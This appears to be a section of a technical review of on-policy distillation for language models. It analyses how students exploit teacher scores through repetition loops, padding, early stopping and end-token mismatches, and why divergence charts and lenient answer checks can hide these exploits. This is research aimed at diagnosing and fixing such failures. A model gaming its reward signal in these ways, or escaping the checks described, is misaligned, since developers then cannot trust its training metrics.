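Repetition was a known problem well before 2026. *MiniLLM* (2023) reports that students, especially small ones, sometimes produced repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly, and treats this as reward hacking. To counter it, the paper samples each token from a mixture of the student's and the teacher's probabilities.

In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how the teacher responds to such text. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without chat training, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. On a fixed set of prompts, the share of responses with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% after. One looping response repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

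The researchers took the repeated phrase from each looping response, built texts with different numbers of copies, and compared the two models on the same following tokens. Sixteen repetitions reduced the KL divergence 63-fold, and the teacher's predictions became more certain. In a second test, they cut looping responses 200 tokens after the loop began and let the teacher write the next 256 tokens. The teacher continued the same loop in 93% of cases. Yu and colleagues call this "student-induced teacher hacking" because the student's text changes the context in which the teacher scores it.

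Training can reinforce a loop. Suppose the student continues the loop with probability 0.90 at each repetition, and the teacher, given the same text, with probability 0.99. Continuing gets an advantage of +0.10, and leaving gets −2.30. The update therefore moves the student towards 0.99, at which point a loop lasts 100 repetitions on average instead of 10. Once the two probabilities are nearly equal, the advantages are close to zero, and training leaves the loop as it is.

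The example fits two descriptions that otherwise seem to conflict. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes the teacher's guidance as vanishing in repetition loops. In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) found that repeated tokens received larger advantages than other tokens throughout training. They distilled three teacher-student pairs, with Qwen2.5-Math students of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Accuracy improved at first. Then, within about 30 updates, nearly every training response ran into the length limit, and the share with highly repetitive endings rose from almost nothing to between 30% and 60%. At the same time, accuracy on separate problems collapsed and the average advantage jumped.

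After the collapse, repeated tokens made up about 30% of the text, and their average advantage was about four to nine times that of other tokens. They therefore supplied about 63% to 79% of the total advantage. Luo and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which more repetition gives repeated tokens more influence on the next update, which causes more repetition.

This feedback can occur even if the first repetition gets no credit for the later agreement. The same parameters produce every token, so training that strengthens repetition deep inside loops can also make new loops more likely. Shortening the span of credit removes the direct incentive to enter a loop, but the teacher still gives higher scores for staying in one.

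Distillation does not always lead to repetition, however. In Yu and colleagues' main pair of models, plain distillation left average accuracy on nine tests at 6.9%, the same as before training, while GRPO raised it to 16.3%. Distillation also lengthened the average response from 13,465 to 22,395 tokens, and 65.5% of responses lacked a final answer in the required format. But with two closely matched models of 1.5 billion parameters, distillation raised accuracy from 37.1% to 45.7% and shortened the average response from 12,543 to 7,657 tokens.

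### Averaging over length

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind TRACE) reports two length exploits in mathematics training. In one run, a post-trained Qwen3-1.7B student learned from a Qwen3-4B teacher further trained with GRPO, and the student's responses kept getting longer. In the other, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned from a GRPO-trained Qwen3-1.7B, and late in training the student wrote only a safe opening, such as "We are given the problem", and stopped. In both runs, the aggregated advantage rose as accuracy fell.

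The explanation starts from the average advantage of a response. Suppose a wrong solution has $m$ tokens with a total advantage of $S$, and the student adds $k$ filler tokens that average $f$. The average for the whole response becomes

$$\frac{S + k f}{m + k} .$$

As $k$ grows, this average approaches $f$, which is close to zero when the teacher finds the filler predictable. Some invented scores show how the average and the total compare:

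| Response | Tokens | Total advantage | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 200 | −100 | −0.50 |
| The same, with 1,800 filler tokens at −0.01 each | 2,000 | −118 | −0.06 |
| Opening sentence only | 10 | +1 | +0.10 |

Padding improves the average token score but worsens the total score, while stopping after the opening improves both. This is consistent with *MiniLLM*, which credited each token with the scores of later tokens, found that this favoured short responses, and divided by length to compensate. Dividing by length weakens the incentive to stop early but creates an incentive to pad.

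The formula explains the rising average better than it explains how the student learned to raise it. Wang and colleagues' update multiplies each token by its own advantage, so a filler token gets no credit for diluting the penalty on the solution. Dilution does weaken the correction of mistakes, as GRPO's division by length does, but filler becomes more likely only if something else reinforces it, such as a teacher that gives a higher probability than the student does to continuing a loop. The early stop is harder to explain, since a competent teacher should give a low probability to ending a solution after one sentence.

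A competing explanation for changes in response length is the training objective. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) varied the direction of the KL divergence separately from whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. The direction largely determined how response length changed. This suggests that a student's influence over its teacher's context may matter less to length than the choice of reverse KL.

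Wang and colleagues tried two repairs, both of which limit extreme token scores. One clips them at fixed bounds. The other replaces $A_t$ with $\mathrm{sign}(A_t)\log(1+|A_t|)$, which turns −10 into −2.4 but preserves the order of the scores. These are average accuracies on seven mathematics tests for the Qwen3-1.7B-Base student, which started at 4.5%:

| Teacher | No repair | Clipping | Logarithm |
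|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO | 28.1% | 28.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 26.7% | 28.1% | 26.8% |

The scores without a repair presumably come from checkpoints before any collapse, since a student that writes only an opening sentence could not reach 28%. The table therefore gives little evidence of how well the repairs prevent the exploits, though Wang and colleagues report that both stabilized training.

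### End tokens that do not match

A model ends a response with a special end token, and some model families have more than one. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. The student ends with an end-of-document token, while the chat-trained teacher gives a higher probability to an end-of-turn token. The student gives the teacher's token a probability of about $10^{-11}$, so it practically never writes that token, and training has almost no chance to reinforce it.

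Suppose the student has finished its answer and gives its own end token a probability of 0.8. The teacher also wants to stop, but gives 0.9 to its own token and 0.001 to the student's. The advantages, with invented probabilities, are:

| Student's next action | Student | Teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop with its own end token | 0.8 | 0.001 | −6.7 |
| Write anything else except an end token | 0.2 | 0.099 | −0.7 |
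| Stop, with both end tokens counted as one action | 0.8 | 0.901 | +0.1 |

Training penalizes the student for stopping at the right moment. In the experiment, the probability of the student's own end token fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero. Many responses ran to the limit of 7,168 tokens, often continuing long after the correct answer.

Letting either token end a response made almost no difference, because the student still never produced the teacher's token and still got the penalty for its own. Three other fixes worked about equally well: moving the teacher's stopping probability onto the student's token, counting both tokens as one action, and allowing only one end token. Counting the tokens as one action also greatly reduced length growth in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The Gemma models have the same end tokens in their settings but tend to use different ones.

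At first, this growth is better described as the result of a faulty training signal than as an exploit. The signal wrongly penalizes stopping, so the student unlearns it, even though continuing also gets a negative score in the example. Once the student can't stop, it may fall into repetition. The teacher's growing agreement with the repeated text then rewards the wrong behaviour, and the run ends in reward hacking.

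The mismatch may also have contributed to Yu and colleagues' results, because their main experiment paired a Qwen3 base student with a post-trained Qwen3 teacher. Their fix, TIDE, limits the penalties for tokens to which the teacher assigns very low probability. It also trains the student directly on the teacher's 16 most probable tokens where the student gives them too little probability, which could teach the student the teacher's end token.

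TIDE raised accuracy from 6.9% to 20.3% and cut average length from 22,395 to 7,294 tokens. With the second part at a quarter of its weight, accuracy was almost the same, at 20.1%, but responses averaged 26,900 tokens. This is consistent with the second part helping the student to stop, though Yu and colleagues did not test the end tokens separately.

Differences in end tokens cannot explain all of these results. The 63-fold drop in divergence comes from repeating a fixed phrase, whatever started the loop. Yang and colleagues note that Luo and colleagues' models did not have the same declared difference in end tokens. Wang and colleagues' base student stopped too early, the opposite of what a penalty on stopping would produce. Yang and colleagues also trained an early checkpoint of another model, K2-Horizon-7B, for 400 updates with the end tokens counted as one action. Its responses grew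 until almost all reached the length limit, and the researchers leave the cause open.

Some temporary growth may come from the short span of credit. If training credited each token with all later disagreement as well, stopping would have an advantage, because it prevents any further disagreement. Let $p$ be the student's probability of stopping and $C$ the divergence it can expect from the rest of the response. Yang and colleagues prove that single-token credit leaves out an upward push on stopping of size

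$$p\,C \ge 0 .$$

If the student stops with probability 0.5 and continuing would add 20 to the divergence, then $C = 10$ and the missing push is 5. As the student comes to match the teacher, $C$ shrinks and so does the missing push. This fits runs in which responses first lengthened and later shortened, although Yang and colleagues offer the missing push only as a possible contributor. A short span, which removed an incentive to cheat in MONA, also removes a reason to stop here.

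### Objective-level hacking

Misplaced token credit can also damage training when the reward comes from an ordinary answer checker. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its sub-networks for each token. They tracked the gap between the token probabilities computed by the software that generates answers and those computed by the software that updates the model. The gap grew during training, even though both programs use the same parameters.

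Dong and colleagues argue that anything that changes the weights of individual tokens adds an unintended term to the objective. For example, GRPO clips tokens whose probability has already moved too far. With $X_t$ for a token's normal contribution to the objective and $\phi_t$ equal to 0 for a clipped token and 1 otherwise, the extra term is

$$\Delta J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t X_t\,(\phi_t - 1)\Bigr].$$

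It subtracts the contribution of every clipped token. If clipping affects some kinds of token more than others, this pattern can influence training along with the reward.

In the experiments, the gap grew faster under stronger token-level clipping. A method that clips whole responses did not show the same growth. Correcting the token weights for the difference between the two programs slowed the growth but did not stop it. The comparison of clipping methods is only indirect evidence about the level of credit assignment, because the two methods also clip very different amounts. Token-level clipping affected 0.1% to 0.4% of tokens, and sequence-level clipping affected 8% to 16% of responses.

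Dong and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking, which they trace to exploitable graders. The distinction is sound, since nobody has identified a type of response that earns undeserved reward through the growing gap, and so there is no exploit in the sense used here. However, the experiments show that how token credit is handled can change what a model learns even if the answer checker stays the same.

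### Unreliable scores late in a response

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that the quality of the teacher's reward also declines systematically further into a response, and that instability starts in later tokens and spreads back to earlier ones. Over whole responses, rewards correlated with correctness even when the teacher failed to improve the student.

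Wang and colleagues found an exception when they subtracted the average advantage of wrong responses from that of correct ones. For the GRPO-trained Qwen3-4B teacher and the base student, the difference stayed negative, so the teacher scored wrong responses higher on average. Yet it was the most accurate of the four teachers they compared. This check takes little work when correct answers are available, and it tests the grader on text that the student writes.

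Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, looked for long stretches of low divergence and found one in more than 60% of the student responses they sampled. But they set their threshold from the lowest values that recent responses had reached, which almost guarantees that a large share of responses would cross it. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how often students get stuck. The paper's comparison of updates is better evidence. Updates from tokens before such a stretch lined up much more closely with the main direction of learning than updates from tokens inside or after it.

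Their fix stops generation once the divergence has stayed low for long enough and discards the text from the start of that stretch onward. For two small Qwen3 students, average accuracy rose slightly, from 30.27% to 31.08%, while average length fell by 60%, from 1,480 to 596 tokens. The method also did better than stopping at random points or at a fixed length of 1,024 tokens. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* proposes the simpler option of training only on the beginning of each response.

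Luo and colleagues instead combined each student response with a complete, good solution to the same problem, and penalized the student for moving too far from a reference model. They report an average improvement of 7.2% over standard distillation, with no collapse into repetition. The good solutions still show the student text that ends properly, even when its own responses do not.

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, found that combining distillation with an answer checker can also be unstable, even though the checker would fail an endless response with no answer. At about 40% of tokens, GRPO's advantage for the whole response and the teacher's score for the token pushed the parameters in conflicting directions. The reward gradient was sometimes thousands of times as large as the teacher's. With Qwen3-1.7B on school mathematics, simple mixtures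 collapsed by update 500, while two versions that reduced or removed the teacher's signal at conflicting tokens stayed stable. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student that was given the correct answer, so the 40% figure may not apply to a larger, separate teacher.

### Obvious text and reassuring charts

The repetition exploit is broad. It appeared with several teachers and many repeated phrases, and it depends on language models' common tendency to continue a pattern already in the text. The safe opening is also broad, because almost any problem can begin with it. The end-token fault is much narrower, because it depends on which tokens a particular student and teacher prefer. Correcting the token probabilities for that pair removes the fault without changing the rest of the training data.

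All of these failures are easy to see in a single response. They also show up in simple statistics, such as average length, the share of responses that reach the length limit and the share without a final answer. Luo and colleagues flag a long response as repetitive if its last 10,000 characters compress to less than a tenth of their size. A loop that keeps changing its wording could escape this test. Near-synonyms escaped the exact-match filter in a similar way, when it was meant to catch repetition that an answer checker had accepted.

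The training signal is far less helpful for detecting exploits. In one of Yu and colleagues' looping responses, the student and teacher ranked the same token first at every position, and the median divergence was 0.0004. A chart of divergence from the teacher would show the same fall whether the student had learned to loop or to reason like its teacher. In the run that ended in "Solution", a surge in KL divergence from the starting model revealed the exploit. Here the reward is the divergence from the teacher, so exploiting it makes the chart look better. Step inflation likewise raised the training reward.

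An accuracy test can also miss the problem. Yang and colleagues graded their students in two ways. When they accepted the last boxed answer anywhere in the response, students could keep their gains even as their responses grew much longer. Checking for the answer only in the final 300 characters was more sensitive to long, redundant endings.
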